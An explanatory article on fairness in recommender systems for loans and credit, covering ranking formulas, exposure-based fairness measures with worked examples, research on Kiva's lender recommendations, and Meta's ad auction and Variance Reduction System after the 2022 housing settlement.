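# Fairness in recommender systems for loans and credit, and their effect on unequal access to finance

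## How borrowers and loans are matched by software

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person. In lending, the items are loans, lenders or borrowers. A comparison site orders loan offers for someone who needs money, a crowdfunding site orders loan requests for people with money to lend, and a bank's app chooses which of the bank's products to show a customer. Researchers who study fairness in these systems examine whether they serve some groups of borrowers worse than others, and whether that difference affects who gets a loan.

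Access to finance is already very uneven. In low- and middle-income economies, 59% of adults borrowed money in 2024, but only 24% borrowed from a formal source, according to World Bank figures reported in *59% of adults in Nigeria and others borrowed in 2024* (Nairametrics, 2025). The World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025) shows that women, poor adults and rural residents were less likely to borrow formally than men, wealthier adults and city dwellers.

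### One request, stage by stage

On a page about the local organisations it works with, Kiva, a US nonprofit whose website lets individuals fund small loans around the world, shows a farmer, Tatiana, who borrowed $850 to pay for autumn work on her farm. Suppose a farmer in much the same position goes looking for $850 on her phone. (Not every system has all the stages that follow, and a farmer who borrows from a neighbour meets none of them.)

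Software may start matching a borrower with loans before she looks for one. Lenders pay for advertisements, and the platform that carries them selects who sees each one, so she may not learn that a seasonal farm loan exists. If she then opens a comparison site or lending app, an eligibility filter uses rules or a score to remove loans or borrowers before any ranking. It might remove loans for salaried workers, or loans that require a credit score she doesn't have. For each remaining loan, a model predicts how she would respond to the offer, and the system ranks the offers by a score based on that prediction. She reads the top few and applies for one. The lender then does its own check, called underwriting, and approves her, refuses her or offers less than she asked for.

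The next version of the model is trained on a record of all these steps. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes every recommender as a similar loop of collecting data on users and items, fitting a model, showing people the results and collecting their responses. The gaps in the record matter as much as its contents. If the filter removed every offer, the data don't show what this farmer would have chosen, and if the lender refused her, they don't show whether she would have repaid.

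The middle steps of the sequence come from online retail. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025), a paper on an online shop's "similar items" display, uses what it calls a standard architecture of retrieval (finding plausible candidates), filtering, scoring and ranking. The display holds up to 16 products, of which four and a half fit on an ordinary desktop screen. On a similar display of loans, a borrower who didn't scroll would not see the loan in twelfth place.

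### How a system scores and orders

Most ranking formulas are variations on one multiplication:

score = predicted chance of a response × value of that response

The response is whatever the operator counts, such as a click, an application or a completed loan. The value is what that response is worth, usually to the operator. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) explains that online shops rank by the chance of a purchase, or by that chance times the price, while short-video apps rank by expected viewing time. Formulas used in practice have more terms. At the shopping platform Shopee, the formula in *OneRank* (2026) multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the predicted chance of a purchase and by the price, then adds a term for advertising revenue and another for relevance to the search. It scores up to 4,096 products per request, and Shopee tunes the weights on the three terms to balance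 the customer's experience against its business aims.

The same multiplication applies to credit. Some comparison sites earn a fee when a user takes out a loan. Credit Karma, a US site that gives people free access to their credit information, earns money this way, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The example below uses invented numbers to show how a score based purely on fees would rank three offers for the farmer.

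| Offer | Yearly interest | Chance she applies | Chance the lender approves | Fee to the site | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit union | 14% | 20% | 30% | $20 | 1.20 |
| Bank | 18% | 15% | 20% | $50 | 1.50 |
| Online lender | 45% | 8% | 70% | $60 | 3.36 |

The most expensive loan comes first and the cheapest comes last. The calculation doesn't use the farmer's sex, her district or the size of her farm. The order is partly due to the fee. If the site ranked only by the chance that she ends up with the loan, the credit union would narrowly come first (0.060 against 0.056 for the online lender).

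The ranking also depends on each applicant's chances of approval. If a salaried applicant with a long credit record has approval chances of 90%, 80% and 95% for the same three offers, and everything else is unchanged, the bank's loan at 18% ranks first with a score of 6.00 and the online lender drops to second with 4.56. The same formula and fees therefore produce a worse list for the person whom cheap lenders usually refuse. This can happen without anyone intending it, but it would take evidence to show whether real sites behave this way.

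### The borrower as user and the borrower as item

In a borrower-facing system, such as a comparison site or a lending app, the borrower is the user and the loans are the items in the list. The value term can be something other than a fee. *Recommendation Engine for Lower Interest Borrowing on Peer to Peer Lending* (2019) describes a recommender for a marketplace where borrowers could either accept a rate set by the platform or let lenders bid. Bidding could bring a lower rate, but with a higher risk that nobody would fund the loan. The software predicted the interest rate and the chance of funding for each option, then suggested the better one for that borrower. It was 91% accurate in predicting whether bidding would succeed, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. These figures don't show whether borrowers who followed the advice paid less.

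In a lender-facing system, the user is instead a person with money to lend, and the borrower is one of the items in the list.

Fairness therefore concerns different people on the two kinds of site. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) separates consumer-side fairness, which concerns how a system treats its users, from provider-side fairness, which concerns the attention that items and the people behind them receive. On a comparison site the farmer is the consumer, so consumer-side fairness would mean that her offers are as good as those a man with similar finances sees. On a lender-facing site the lenders are the consumers, and the farmer's interests fall on the provider side. The concern there is whether her request gets reasonable exposure, meaning the attention it can expect from its positions in the lists where it appears. Making a lender-facing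 system perfectly fair to its users could do nothing for borrowers.

Researchers also choose whom to protect. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023), which worked with 110,371 lending actions by 4,005 Kiva lenders, used two protected groups. It defined one by loan size, covering about 4% of loans, and the other as loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. Both definitions come from patterns on the platform, and neither comes from a statute. (Measures of fairness differ as well, and they can disagree about the same list.)

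A bank's own product offers are a separate case because there is only one lender. *Rethinking Financial Service Promotion With Hybrid Recommender Systems at PicPay* (2023) describes a list of 15 suggestions in PicPay, a Brazilian payments app that then had 30 million monthly users. The software picks them from a catalogue that includes loans, using each customer's credit profile among other data, and the company often uses the list to promote products it considers strategic. Other lenders let software choose the terms too. The system in *Multi-Treatment-DML* (2025) draws up several candidate offers for each user, each with its own credit limit, interest rate and repayment term. It predicts what each offer would be worth to the lender over three months and sends the most valuable one. It also sets aside a share of users for exploration, to collect data for the next model on offers the current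 one would not have made. In live tests the method raised profitability, as intended, but this result does not show whether more people got credit they could afford.

Unfairness is harder to see from outside in this third case, because two customers with different offers each have only a price to compare, not a list.

### Kiva

Much of the published research on fairness in lender-facing systems uses Kiva, partly because the organisation has given academics access. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues had worked with Kiva for about five years when they published *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026). The paper reports that, as of early 2026, 2.1 million lenders had chosen loans totalling $2.4 billion for 6 million borrowers in 79 countries. Kiva counts 2.9 million loans, an average of a little over $800 each, so an $850 farm loan is close to average.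 In 2025 its lenders funded $166 million, according to Kiva's *Finances* page.

Kiva explains its lending process with the example of Margarita, who wants $1,000 to expand a tortilla business. She applies to CrediCampo, a local microfinance institution and one of Kiva's lending partners. CrediCampo pays her the money and posts her request on Kiva, where 32 people fund it with $25 or more each. Kiva sends the total to CrediCampo. As Margarita repays, the money goes back to the lenders' accounts, and they can lend it again. Lenders earn no interest, but most borrowers pay interest to the local partner to help cover its costs.

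The order of these steps affects how the research should be read. Margarita has her money before any Kiva lender sees her photograph. Kiva says partners usually pay out first because applicants tend to need cash at once, for stock or a harvest. If nobody funds the request, the borrower keeps the loan and still owes it, while the partner bears the cost and has less to lend to the next applicant. When Kiva began to allow partly funded loans, its *Field Partner updates FAQ* gave the same reason why borrowers would not feel the change. Kiva's direct loans to entrepreneurs in the United States are the exception, because Kiva pays those out only after the crowd has funded the full amount.

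If a new ranking brings more funding to loans from a neglected region, most of the borrowers in those listings already had their loans. The ranking can still change how much capital the region's lending partners have left for future borrowers. That effect could be large, but funding rates on the site don't measure it directly.

Kiva lenders can search and filter loans themselves, but Kiva also personalises search results, fills carousels with suggested loans, and emails recommendations to lenders who have repaid money in their accounts. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues held workshops with nine Kiva employees, but no borrowers, on what would make these recommendations fair. One employee suggested rotating loans the way a farmers' market moves its vendors between good and bad stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders who deserves money. Several thought that showing people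 loans like those they had already backed would keep them lending, which helps borrowers as a whole, although one of them granted that this can't be done "without privileging some loans over others".

The farmer would have one advantage on Kiva. Agriculture was its lenders' most popular category in 2024, according to Kiva's *Annual report 2024*.

### What it means to have access to credit

Access to credit means obtaining a suitable loan at an affordable price. People can fall short of that without ever receiving a refusal. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), a survey of 6,525 small US businesses, puts figures on the different ways it happens. Among firms that applied for financing, 42% got all they asked for, 36% got some or most of it and 22% got none. Price is another way to lose out: 60% of firms that borrowed from online lenders found the cost higher than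 they had expected, against 32% at large banks. And 15% of all firms needed money but never applied, including 4% that stayed away because they expected a refusal. (The firms are a convenience sample, so the shares are approximate.)

Firms that never apply are the hardest for any matching system to account for, because they leave no record of an application or refusal. A lender could therefore report equal approval rates for every group even if firms in one group had mostly stopped applying.

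Households show a similar pattern, with a wide gap by race. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) found that one-third of US adults who applied for credit in 2025 were refused or got less than they requested. For Black applicants the share was 54%, more than twice the share for White applicants, and Black and Hispanic applicants still fared worse after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as income and age. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from lenders' decisions and how much from applicants' finances. Black adults were also more likely to use alternatives that are typically expensive. That year, 15% of them took out a payday loan, a pawn loan or something similar, compared with 4% of White adults.

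A recommendation affects only the early steps toward a loan. A farmer has to see a suitable offer, apply for it, be approved and accept the terms, and her chance of getting a loan is the product of her chances at each step. If a fairer ranking doubles the number of farmers who see an offer, the number of loans doubles only if their chances at the later steps stay the same, and if the lender's rules exclude all of them, none of them will get a loan.

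Users may be refused credit that a platform recommends to them. From 2018 to 2021, Credit Karma told users they were "pre-approved" for credit cards and other products from outside companies. The FTC (2022) alleged that for many of these offers, almost a third of applicants were denied, and the company agreed to a $3 million settlement. In Credit Karma's own tests, "pre-approved" drew more clicks than a message saying users' odds were "excellent", so a ranking model trained to predict clicks would have scored the misleading version higher.

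Vassøy and Langseth remark that a wrong suggestion in a recommendation list is usually just an item the user doesn't care for. A wrong suggestion can do more harm when the item is a loan or credit card. When Credit Karma's users applied for cards, the card companies made a formal check of their credit reports, a "hard pull", which generally lowers a person's credit score. Users whom the companies refused got no card and would usually have a lower score if they applied to another lender.

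## Measuring whether a matching system treats borrowers fairly

On a lender-facing site, whether a lender notices a borrower's request depends largely on its rank in the list. Most fairness measures therefore start with an estimate of how much attention each rank receives, usually the share of the list's viewers who examine the item at that rank. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) explains that a site can measure this share with eye-tracking or estimate it by swapping items between ranks. Researchers without such data often assume a weight of 1/log₂(1 + rank), which gives the first item a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29.

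### Ten loans in a list

The ten loan requests below are invented. Six are large and four are small. The last column gives the chance that a lender who looks at the request puts money into it.

| Rank | Loan | Weight | Chance a lender who looks contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 2 | Large | 0.63 | 9.8% |
| 3 | Large | 0.50 | 9.6% |
| 4 | Large | 0.43 | 9.4% |
| 5 | Large | 0.39 | 9.2% |
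| 6 | Small | 0.36 | 9.0% |
| 7 | Large | 0.33 | 8.8% |
| 8 | Small | 0.32 | 8.6% |
| 9 | Small | 0.30 | 8.4% |
| 10 | Small | 0.29 | 8.2% |

A system that simply sorts by lenders' interest produces exactly this order.

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's exposure as the position weight it can expect, and a group's exposure as the average over its members. The ten weights add up to 4.54, and the small loans hold 1.26 of that. They are 40% of the loans and get 28% of the exposure. Per loan, the comparison is:

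exposure ratio = (1.26 ÷ 4) / (3.28 ÷ 6) = 0.315 / 0.547 = 0.58

A ratio of 1 means that each group gets exposure in proportion to its size, a condition known as demographic parity. Lenders use the same form of ratio to compare approval rates between groups. According to *Personalized Fairness-aware Re-ranking for Microlending* (2019), Kiva's stated aim is to give borrowers from different demographic groups a fair chance of being recommended, and demographic parity is one interpretation of that aim.

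The ratio of 0.58 depends on the assumed weights, which are high for loans near the bottom of the list. *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) describes Kiva's page as rows of 11 to 20 loans, with four visible in each row until the lender pages to the right. If nobody paged, every weight after the fourth would be zero, and so would the ratio for this list.

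### Bringing merit in

Demographic parity does not depend on whether lenders want the loans. Singh and Joachims use six job applicants to show how this can make a ranking less useful. The three men suit between 79% and 81% of employers and the three women between 76% and 78%. Equalising the two groups' exposure lowers a standard score for the list's usefulness by only 0.4%. But if the women suited 1% to 3% of employers, parity would produce the same ranking, with roughly every second applicant unsuitable.

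Their alternative divides exposure by merit:

exposure of group A ÷ average merit of group A = exposure of group B ÷ average merit of group B

When merit is measured by lenders' interest, the small loans in the ten-loan list average 8.55% and the large ones 9.47%. The small loans therefore have 90% as much merit as the large ones but 58% as much exposure, and dividing 58% by 90% gives 0.64.

Equal opportunity is a related measure, which compares only the members of each group who deserve a good result. For yes-or-no decisions, Vassøy and Langseth write it as:

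P(selected | deserving, group A) = P(selected | deserving, group B)

Fairness measures for rankings use exposure in place of selection, and someone has to decide which loans count as deserving. If a loan needs at least an 8.5% chance of receiving a contribution, all six large loans and two small ones qualify. Those two small loans get 61% as much exposure as the large loans.

Now move the small loan in sixth place up the list, so that each loan it passes drops one place.

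| Order | Small loans' share of exposure | Parity ratio | Merit-based ratio | Equal-opportunity ratio | Contributions per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 42.3 |
| Sixth moves to third | 31% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 42.3 |
| Sixth moves to first | 42% | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 41.8 |

Moving the loan to third place changes little, because attention is concentrated at the very top. Moving it to first place overshoots on every measure, but by different amounts. An operator could correctly describe the last list as close to equal or as favouring small loans by half.

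To reach exact parity, the site could show the last order on 86% of visits and the original order on the other 14%. Singh and Joachims use random mixtures of this kind. They suggest basing the random choice on the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list again.

With the whole change, lenders lose about 1% of their contributions. The loss is small because lenders like all ten loans nearly equally, just as employers liked the applicants nearly equally in the first version of the hiring example.

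Both merit-based measures are weak because they depend on how merit is defined. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that a tiny advantage in relevance might come from 3% of employers being biased against women, but they don't address the problem. The same thing can happen with loans. In *The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023), an employee describes Kiva lenders who won't fund beauty salons because salons don't feel important. If merit means what lenders would choose, a salon loan has low merit, and the formula counts its low exposure as fair. A site could instead define merit as the borrower's need or likelihood of repayment, and the formula would work just as well. Saito and Joachims (2022) add in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to merit rather than to merit squared or some other function of merit.

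### One loan at a time

In the list with a small loan at the top, the other three small loans are still in eighth, ninth and tenth place, so their borrowers have gained nothing from a group ratio of 1.08. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that, under their method, exposure within a group can still fall as steeply as before.

Individual fairness is the principle that similar cases should get similar treatment. Applied to exposure, it means that each loan's exposure should be proportional to its merit. No single list can achieve this. Here, the tenth loan has 18% less merit than the first but 71% less exposure. A site can only come close by rotating loans through the most visible positions over many lists.

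In the simplest model, a loan's clicks equal its exposure times its merit. If the principle is applied to clicks, they must be proportional to merit, so every loan needs the same exposure, which means a random order. In the ten-loan list, a random order would still bring 41.3 contributions per 100 visits, but in a list of mostly unsuitable loans it would be close to useless.

Kiva has worked with a different version of individual fairness, which Burke and colleagues describe as equalising how long each loan takes to fill. A request that fills sooner gets money to the local partner sooner. In the year they plotted, most loans filled within four days. After that, lender interest dropped to a low plateau, then rose slightly as the 30-day listing period ran out.

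Sarkar and Alvari (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Online Microfinance Platforms*, looked for gaps in funding time among 143,856 Kiva loans from 2010 to 2014. The average funding time was 12.5 days, with a standard deviation of 14.6 days. After adjusting for features of the loan and the economy of the borrower's country, they estimated that retail loans took four days longer than other loans and arts loans six days less. These gaps appeared only after the adjustment, so the result depends heavily on whether they adjusted for the right things. They did not adjust for borrowers' photographs or stories. They also defined funding time as the time until a loan is fully funded, so the average leaves out the borrowers who did worst, those whose requests never filled.

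### Comparing the offers borrowers see

On a borrower-facing site, each borrower gets her own list of loans, so measuring fairness means comparing those lists. Jin and colleagues describe how a system influenced by age, sex or race could recommend loans with higher interest rates to older people, women or ethnic minorities. Deleting age, sex and race from the data is not enough to prevent this. Vassøy and Langseth call that approach "fairness through unawareness" and note that researchers widely reject it because other data carry the same biases.

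One way to compare prices is to average the interest rates in a list, weighting each by the attention its position gets:

price shown = sum of (weight × interest rate) ÷ sum of weights

In the earlier fee example, the farmer's list showed the online lender (45%) first, then the bank (18%) and the credit union (14%), for a position-weighted average rate of 29.7%. The salaried applicant's list put the bank first and the online lender second, for an average of 25.1%. Both people saw the same three offers at the same rates, but the farmer's average was 4.6 percentage points higher. Since their credit records differ, this gap alone doesn't prove unfairness. The same gap between a man and a woman with matching finances would be strong evidence of it.

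Quality needs its own measure, and the formulas for yes-or-no decisions fit fairly well here. Equal opportunity would mean that the site shows suitable loans to suitable borrowers equally often in each group. Equalized odds adds a condition about mistakes:

P(shown | unsuitable, group A) = P(shown | unsuitable, group B)

This condition matters for credit, where a refused application can lower the borrower's score.

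Showing a borrower the cheapest offers first can also lower her average chance of approval, and no fairness formula determines whether that order is better for her. If the site listed the farmer's offers from cheapest to most expensive, the average price shown to her would fall from 29.7% to 22.5%, but the average chance of approval, weighted in the same way, would fall from 46% to 36%.

A price gap of zero does not mean that anyone has a good offer. The site could close the gap by showing the salaried applicant offers in the same order as the farmer, so that both saw 29.7%. This is called levelling down: closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Publishing each group's price as well as the difference would reveal it.

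### Better scores, no more money

Levelling down can happen with exposure as well, and there are subtler ways for a score to improve while borrowers gain nothing.

Saito and Joachims give an example with two items and two users, which could equally be two loans and two lenders. The first lender finds loan A relevant with probability 0.8 and loan B with probability 0.3. For the second lender, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. Only the top-ranked loan gets any attention. Total merit is 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so a ranking that is fair by exposure gives them 1.3 and 0.7 units of exposure. Loan B can then expect 0.28 interested lenders, fewer than the 0.35 it could expect if the site ordered the loans at random.

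They propose two other tests. No item should do worse than it would in a random order, and no item should do better with another item's positions than with its own. Loan B fails both, since it would get 0.42 with A's positions. In their other example, a hiring site that shows men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones can pass an exposure test perfectly.

Exposure can also come from visitors who are unlikely to lend. Burke and colleagues report that logged-in visitors to Kiva are much more likely to lend than anonymous ones, many of whom are just exploring. Suppose 60% of visits to the ten-loan list are anonymous, and the site moves the small loan to first place for those visitors only. The parity ratio rises from 0.58 to 0.85, although logged-in visitors see the same list as before.

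Clicks are closer to funding, but they can also mislead. Kiva judges its recommendations by how often people add a loan to their online basket, which Burke and colleagues describe as one step removed from funding. This is a sensible choice because lenders fund loans for many reasons, and basket additions are easier to connect to the list. Still, a visitor can fill a basket and leave without funding a loan. Even completed funding brings most of the listed borrowers no new credit, because they already have their loans.

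### Measures that cannot all hold

In the example, small loans should get 40% of the exposure under demographic parity and about 38% under the merit-based rule. The two shares are close because the groups have similar average merit, and they would be equal only if the averages were the same. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) note in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* that many group measures cannot be satisfied at the same time. They interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at seven large technology companies and found that these practitioners struggle to define fairness at all, partly because users and providers want different things.

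A lending site that promotes small loans would lose the fewest contributions by showing them to lenders with varied tastes, who are the most likely to accept them. Those lenders would then get lists that fit their preferences less well than other lenders' lists fit theirs. The Kiva data in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* suggest that the same lenders would be affected repeatedly, because most of those who were open to the protected loan-size group were also open to the least-funded countries. Spreading the promotion evenly would treat lenders alike but show more of the promoted loans to people who won't fund them, so it would score better than targeting on fairness to lenders and worse on money reaching small borrowers.

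### Legal groups and neglected groups

Singh and Joachims point out that in law "protected" refers to traits such as sex, race, age, disability and religion, but they use the word more broadly. A lending platform has reason to track both the legally protected groups and those underserved in its own market, such as small loans or rural districts. It needs to track them separately because closing a gap for one group can open a gap for another.

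Suppose women posted the requests at ranks 1, 5, 7, 8 and 10 of the original list. They are half the borrowers and get 51% of the exposure, so the list passes a check by sex. But the small loans get 0.58 times as much exposure as the large ones. The site corrects this by moving the sixth-ranked loan, which a man requested, to the top. The list now passes the check by loan size, but the women's share of exposure has dropped to 42%.

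A platform has to find its neglected groups in its own data, and they may not be the ones an outsider would guess. In Sarkar and Alvari's main regression, larger Kiva loans took longer to fund, by about four days for each standard deviation in size, which is the opposite of the ten-loan example. Loans to women filled about four days faster than loans to men. Yet Kiva lends mostly to women (historically about 80% of its loans) because women have less access to finance elsewhere. Some of the employees whom Smith and colleagues interviewed had noticed this. Ratios can't settle whether equal opportunity should be judged within Kiva's marketplace, where men wait longer, or in the wider world.

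Singh and Joachims call their merit-based exposure rule a "disparate treatment" constraint and a similar rule for clicks a "disparate impact" constraint. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, calls the second label misleading because the rule doesn't match the legal definition. In law, disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, so a site could meet the researchers' constraint and still have a legal problem.

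### What people at Kiva mean by fairness

Smith and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams and found four ways of thinking about fairness. Some employees judged fairness by results and wanted Kiva to do the most good or lose the least money. Others wanted equal opportunity, which one described as filling the gaps where nobody else invests. Some talked about how lenders judge who is worthy of a loan. Others talked about duty, meaning the rules Kiva has an obligation to everyone to follow. One employee in this last group rejected the idea that the outcome depends on the marketplace alone, saying "We're responsible for who gets funded and who doesn't."

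These views lead to different lists, and the paper describes several, with popular, underfunded, high-risk or low-risk loans at the top. Each fits some idea of fairness that employees held. Employees also disagreed about the facts. Several thought that the loans that change lives most are often the riskiest. One thought this was a fallacy, because a repaid $25 can be lent again to someone else, but warned that prioritising repayment could favour local partners that charge high interest. One employee said Kiva had learned how far it could push loans on lenders, and if lenders left, there would be no money to share out fairly.

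Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues later held three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, where they asked nine employees to design fair search results for a new lender and fair emails for existing lenders. The researchers sorted what the employees said using a theory from workplace research that distinguishes fair outcomes (distributive justice), fair processes (procedural justice), and fairness in how people are treated and portrayed (interactional justice). Exposure ratios and funding times measure only the fairness of outcomes.

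Many of the employees' concerns were about how borrowers are portrayed. One guessed that a large, clear picture of a smiling face would attract more lenders, and said this isn't fair "because we're priming them". An employee in the earlier study noted that people in some cultures may be less likely to smile in a photograph. Two loan requests could alternate at the same rank, with identical exposure and a ratio of exactly 1, and the smiling borrower's request might still be funded days earlier. Text is also a problem, because Kiva made the borrower's page collapsible after lenders felt overwhelmed, and many of them apparently never open the full story.

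Worries about process mostly concerned who chooses the loans. One employee wanted lenders to decide on arrival whether to pick loans themselves or have Kiva pick. Another feared that personalised lists become an "echo chamber". The researchers propose tracking things that no exposure formula includes, such as the emotion a photograph conveys, the depth of information lenders get, and the share of lenders who search for themselves rather than rely on recommendations.

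When the groups had to name three indicators, they most often chose lender conversion (the number of lenders who become repeat users) and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly full. Lender conversion is a little surprising, since it measures how well Kiva serves lenders. The employees argued that lenders who keep coming back will fund more borrowers. They may well be right, but a site could have high conversion while filling only its most popular loans. One participant wasn't sure that funding speed measured fairness either, even for loans posted on the same day.

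Much less is known about what lenders think. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) used Kiva as an example in interviews with 30 students at a US university, who were not a sample of Kiva lenders. Very few had thought about fairness to the people being recommended. Once they had, many cared about it, but several wanted the site to tell them about any adjustment for fairness and leave the choice to them. One called such adjustments manipulative "in some sort of way". NextBillion's *What Happened to the Microfinance Organization Kiva?* (2023) describes a woman in Minnesota who had lent through the site for about a decade and noticed in August 2021 that it had become harder to find the interest rate a borrower might pay. Her complaint was about missing information, which a fairer ordering of loans wouldn't have fixed.

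Samples of this size can show that a concern exists, but not how common it is. The Kiva samples are also skewed, since a co-author who heads data science at Kiva suggested the first interviewees for the 2023 study, and some of the nine workshop participants had already taken part in another study. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) adds that interviews like these give designers general categories, which they must then develop further into working measures.

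The largest gap is that no borrowers took part in either Kiva study, so employees had to guess at their views. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that reaching borrowers across the world raises logistical, language and ethical problems, and that privacy rules kept the researchers from getting lenders' details. They suggest working through local partners in future. They also warn that an open feedback channel could make things worse if mainly the most vocal and easiest-to-reach people use it.

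## Who is shown advertisements for credit

Suppose a credit union wants to advertise an $850 seasonal loan for farmers. It asks Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to show the advertisement to every adult in its area, men and women alike. These instructions make the farmer from the earlier examples eligible to see the advertisement, but they don't guarantee that she will.

### The auction

Each time Meta has space for an advertisement on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. The one with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

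total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is Meta's estimate of how good the image and text are. Apart from the quality score, this is the same formula that ranks loan offers, which multiplies the chance of a response by its value. Advertisers generally give Meta a budget and let its software bid for them, so Meta's models set all three terms and the advertiser doesn't see them.

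In an example auction with invented numbers, a credit union bids $5 per click to advertise to two neighbours, and the strongest rival advertisement has a total value of 0.055 for each of them.

| | Bid | Estimated action rate | Quality score | Total value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male farmer | $5 | 1.0% | 0.010 | 0.060 | Sees the loan |
| Female farmer | $5 | 0.8% | 0.010 | 0.050 | Sees the rival |

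Suppose a credit union asks Meta to advertise a loan to everyone in an area. Meta predicts that one woman is a fifth less likely to click than a man, and so doesn't show her the advertisement. If the same thing happens across the area, mostly men see the advertisement, even though the formula for choosing advertisements doesn't include sex. Meta bases its prediction on her past behaviour and that of people who resemble her. The final audience therefore reflects Meta's predictions as well as the advertiser's choices, as described in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025).

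Delivery can skew even if Meta predicts a 1% chance for both neighbours. If clothing shops bid heavily for women, the strongest competing advertisement for her screen might have a total value of 0.065, and the loan advertisement would lose there again. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes an advertisement for careers in science and technology that reached more men because such competition made women more expensive to reach. Groups may also differ in how often they respond, in which case even perfectly accurate predictions skew delivery.

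The advertiser's goal matters as well. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was using Google search advertisements to promote a website with advice and grants for small businesses. The agency wanted equal numbers of men and women. When it told Google to maximise clicks, 55% of the views went to men. When it told Google to maximise "conversions" (a second click, on the website itself), 48.6% did. Men clicked on the first campaign's advertisements more often, which may explain the difference, but the researchers couldn't see inside Google's auction to check. (These shares leave out people whose sex Google had not inferred.)

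### Paired advertisements

A skewed audience doesn't prove that the platform caused the skew. More White users than Black users may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have spent more on one group. In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues controlled for this by running pairs of advertisements aimed at the same balanced audience at the same time, so that outside conditions affected both equally. If one reached more men than the other, the difference came from how the platform's software handled their content. In their Facebook tests, more than 80% of the people who saw bodybuilding advertisements were men.

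Researchers then used the method on job and housing ads and found skew by race and sex. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied it to ads for colleges. The study paired for-profit colleges with public ones that also admitted most applicants and offered online degrees, but had a different racial mix of students. In one pair, 79% of the for-profit college's students were Black, compared with 7% at the public university. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users in all three pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in two. The skew was larger when the ads used the colleges' own style.

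Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers inferred it from location. They built the audience from voter records, taking only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from others, and then used Meta's report of where people saw the advertisement.

Their explanation is that the system may predict a higher response from a Black user to an ad for a for-profit college because other Black users have responded to such ads before. The same could happen with expensive lenders whose past customers were mostly Black. That is only an analogy, though, because these audits tested ads for colleges, jobs and homes, not loans.

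### The 2022 settlement

In August 2018 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint about housing advertisements on Facebook. The Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022, its first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, and Meta settled the same day without admitting wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, stop targeting housing advertisements with a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and build a system to reduce skew by sex and estimated race in who was shown the advertisements.

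The settlement covers only housing advertisements, but its definition of housing includes residential mortgages. Its binding targets therefore applied to advertisements for mortgages but not to those for farm loans, credit cards or personal loans. Meta chose to extend the new system to credit and employment advertisements, though it had no legal obligation to.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

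The system compares two ratios for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the advertisements, from any advertiser, that the targeted people saw on Meta over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular advertisement. (Each display of an advertisement counts as one view, or "impression".) The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

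variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and 400 of an advertisement's first 1,000 views go to men. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%, so 100 of the 1,000 views would have to move from women to men to bring the variance to zero. The sum is halved because it counts each of those views twice, as one too many for women and one too few for men. For race, the sum has four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

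This measure can count an uneven split between men and women as balanced. If an advertiser targets 100 men who each saw 300 advertisements in the past month and 100 women who each saw 200, the eligible ratio for men is 0.6. The system then aims for a 60:40 split, and an even split would have a variance of 10%. The ratio excludes people who didn't use Meta's apps that month.

While an advertisement is running, Meta keeps measuring its variance and reduces it by applying a multiplier to the bid for each viewer. In the example of the two neighbours, either of two changes would close the gap between them. A multiplier of 1.3 on the bid for the woman would raise the loan's total value for her to 0.062, so she would see it too. A multiplier of 0.8 on the bid for the man would cut the total value for him to 0.050, so neither neighbour would see it.

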